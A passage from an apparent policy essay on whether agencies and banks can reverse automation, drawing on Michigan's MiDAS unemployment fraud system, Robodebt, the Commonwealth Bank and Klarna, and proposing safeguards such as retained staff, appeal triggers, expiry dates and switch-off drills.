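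Software contracts create further delays. In November 2022, Michigan chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS and expected the new system by 2025, but it did not start until 9 November 2026. To move the records, the agency closed its website, phone lines and local offices for a week (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*). Claimants could catch up on missed paperwork afterwards, but some risked late payments. A large bank could not stop monitoring its customers for a week to make a similar change.

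The agency has not gone back to working by hand either. Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that officials want to automate standard procedures so that staff have more time for complicated claims. This is sensible, provided the staff keep the authority to overrule the system.

Managers may also be reluctant to stop using an AI system. Karanicolas suggests that agencies may keep a failing system because they have already spent so much on it. A government may have budgeted for future savings, so stopping would leave a shortfall. Firms face competition too. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports an EY survey in which 47% of AI decision-makers knew of their organisation bypassing its own governance process to deploy AI faster. A bank that kept 23 analysts in reserve would have higher costs than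 a bank that kept none. Regulators could remove this disadvantage by requiring every bank to keep some manual capacity, much as they require banks to hold capital.

### Firms and agencies that changed course

Some institutions have recently taken work back from AI quickly. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot was taking calls. The staff's union objected that calls were increasing. The bank apologised in August and let the staff keep their jobs. It could reverse the decision within weeks because the people who knew the work had barely begun to leave.

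In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Its chief executive admitted in May 2025 that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again. However, customer service agents are much easier to find and train than bank examiners, and their mistakes are noticed sooner because unhappy customers complain.

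Public agencies have found it easiest to drop systems during a trial. According to Karanicolas, the US patent office tested a search tool called Sigma but never put it into use, because it saved time only for staff with a background in computer science. Amsterdam, with the childcare scandal in mind, built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. It tried the model on real applications in 2023, found new biases, and abandoned it. Caseworkers were still doing the job, so the city lost little except the money it had spent.

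### What keeps the option open

Of all the safeguards, relying on staff has the best evidence. Michigan's staff noticed the false accusations and told the director, who acted. The agency still had people who could decide cases, so it could move all fraud findings back to them in the same month. Staff are a weaker safeguard if nobody listens to them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving frontline workers better ways to report problems and having senior managers spend some time serving the public.

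Retained staff also need regular practice without the agent. Nobody has measured how much is enough in compliance work.

Appeals to a person help those who use them. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges in Michigan reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions across all kinds of cases. But people had appealed only 4,955 of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period, or about 7%, and the other 62,784 went unchallenged. An agency that relied on appeals to correct the system's mistakes would therefore have missed most of them.

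Winning an appeal also did little for anyone else. The Australian department kept sending averaged debts even as tribunals rejected them. Karanicolas proposes requiring an agency to reassess the whole system once successful appeals pass a set number. In Michigan this could have led to a review long before most of the accused had found a lawyer. The Royal Commission wanted tribunals to publish their important first rulings so that lawyers could see a pattern. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

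Legal bans have a mixed record. In January 2017 Michigan's governor signed a law banning fraud findings without human verification, but the agency had stopped the practice 17 months earlier. The law makes it harder to start again but does not ensure that human review is good, as the 44% reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney concluded that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better and may help with larger-scale harm, though this is untested. He also found that they do little about the deeper reasons governments build schemes like Robodebt.

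An expiry date, like the one in Utah's agreement on acne prescriptions, makes the agency justify continuing to use the system. A one-year limit on MiDAS would have required someone to defend the fraud findings in October 2014, when the agency apparently had reason to doubt its data. An expiry date fails if renewal becomes a formality, or if the staff who could do the work have left and the agency has to renew. Karanicolas therefore advises agencies to plan, before they start using a system, how they will retire it.

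The agency also has to know what will happen when it switches the system off. In April 2020, as claims surged, Michigan removed many of its automated fraud filters because they were stopping too many legitimate claims. It switched them back on between 22 May and 29 June, according to a review by the State of Michigan. The filters were easy to turn off, but nobody was there to do their job because the state had moved its fraud investigators to processing new claims. The Washington Times (2023) reported that payments became faster, but that a third of the 60 claims auditors sampled contained suspicious statements that someone should have followed up.

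A bank could use a drill to find out in advance whether its staff can take the work back. Suppose it gets 50,000 alerts a year, or about 200 each working day. If it switched its agent off for two days every quarter, six analysts would clear about 120 of the 400 alerts that arrived during each drill. Managers would learn how many more people they needed, which alerts could safely wait, and whether the analysts could still reach the records without the agent. They could then switch the agent back on to clear the other 280.
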